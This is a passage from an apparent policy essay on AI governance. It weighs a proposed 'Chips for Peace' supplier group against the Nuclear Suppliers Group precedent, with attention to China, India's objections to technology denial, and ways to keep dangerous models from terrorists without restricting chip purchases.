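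The nuclear precedent is more encouraging. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because both superpowers, while still competing with each other, wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists while still disagreeing about chips. But a limit on publishing models could hurt companies that both governments want to succeed, whereas nuclear suppliers did not have to give up their main civilian products.

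India's complaint about technology denial also reflects its experience with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. For decades, the group's members restricted nuclear trade with India. An AI supplier group could likewise protect its members' commercial lead in the name of security. Excluding China would strengthen the suspicion that it was doing so, as would a rule that let rich countries train any model they liked while others had to apply for chips.

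Chips for Peace proposes sharing the benefits of AI with countries that join. This would help, but those countries would still depend on the suppliers' goodwill. It would be better to separate the duty to stop terrorists from the effort to limit China's computing power. Governments could require checks on people who order synthetic DNA and secure storage for the most dangerous closed models, and make it a crime to knowingly help a weapons project, without restricting any country's right to buy chips. India objected to resolution 1540 in 2004 and now trains other countries' officials to carry it out, so it might accept such an obligation.
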